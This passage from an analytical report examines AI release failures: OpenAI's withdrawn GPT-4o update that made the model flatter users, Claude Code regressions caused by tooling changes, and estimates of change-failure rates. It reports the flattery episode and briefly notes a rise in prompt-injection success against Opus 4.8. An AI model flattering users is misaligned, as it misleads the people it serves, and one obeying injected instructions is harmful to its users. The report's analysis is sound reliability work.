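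OpenAI explained the cause in a post on May 2. It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such problems as a reason to block a launch.

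The quick rollback was a sign of good practice, but the decision to launch was not, because people had noticed a problem and OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers. The episode is better evidence of a gap in the tests than of a hurried schedule, since none of the tests measured flattery and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that running them for a few more days would have helped.

### Faults in the software around the model

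A model can also seem to get worse even when its weights have not changed. In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its coding tool and related products.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce waiting | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
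| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| An instruction to write shorter answers | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

At least one of the three was active on 41 of the 47 days between March 4 and April 20. Companies that called the models directly through the API were unaffected, which is good evidence that the weights did not cause the problem.

Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March, but they were hard to distinguish from the usual user complaints, and its own tests did not at first reproduce the faults. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

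The instruction to write shorter answers had also passed several weeks of testing. When Anthropic later used a broader set of tests, one showed a 3 percent drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction immediately. Broader testing would have helped more here than longer testing. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to the tool's standing instructions, and to introduce risky changes gradually.

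Frequent model releases may make faults like these more likely, even though the faults were not in a new model. Anthropic added the instruction because Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, and shipped it the day that model launched. Each new model behaves a little differently, so developers must adjust the software around it, and any adjustment can go wrong.

A fault in the weights is usually slower to correct unless the lab goes back to an older model. Opus 4.7's faults lasted until Opus 4.8 arrived 42 days later. But AI Central reports that one type of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, succeeded against Opus 4.8 about 7 percent of the time, up from 2.3 percent. Anthropic disclosed the increase in the system card and released the model.

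Some faults never reach the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model after finding problems its tests had missed, then restored limited access after adding safeguards.

### How often releases fail

OpenAI's notes and announcements record 14 changes to ChatGPT's general text models between August 2024 and July 2025. If the GPT-4o update was the only one OpenAI had to withdraw, the change fail rate was 1 in 14, or 7 percent. That would be good by UKHSA's benchmark, but with so few changes the true rate could be from under 1 percent to 34 percent.

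Claude Code changes much more often than any model. Its version number went from 2.1.101 on April 10 to 2.1.116 on April 20, or about one and a half versions a day. At that pace, Anthropic would have released about 70 versions during the 47 days in which it introduced and corrected the three faults. Three faults in 70 versions is a rate of about 4 percent. This is an estimate, since Anthropic may have skipped some numbers, made some changes outside the numbered versions, or had other faults it did not describe.

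Both rates are respectable, but repairs took far longer than the one-hour benchmark. OpenAI needed about four days and Anthropic between 4 and 34. The comparison is somewhat harsh because engineers notice a crashed website at once, while a slight drop in answer quality is hard to tell apart from ordinary bad answers. In the Claude Code case, much of the delay was in recognizing that something was wrong.

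The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Anthropic released six Opus versions from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 and is not known to have withdrawn any because of a fault. If only withdrawals count, the rate is zero. It rises to one in six if Opus 4.7 counts, since Anthropic corrected its faults in the next version, and to one in three if Opus 4.8 also counts, since it was easier to attack in one known way.

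There is no comparable public figure from before releases sped up, because nobody has published a full list of changes and failures for 2023 and 2024. Labs may also disclose more faults now than they did then. Even with a complete list, an analyst could detect only a large change in the failure rate. If a lab's rate doubled from 7 to 14 percent, the analyst would need about 300 releases from each period to have a good chance of detecting it. At ChatGPT's recent pace of about 14 changes a year, 300 releases would take more than 20 years.

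Failures per million conversations would give an answer much sooner, because each release produces so many conversations. OpenAI already estimates such rates before launch and monitors the actual rates afterward. It could not fairly compare its published forecast for GPT-5.5 with what happened because it had since changed the method. OpenAI says it will prioritize such comparisons in future system cards.
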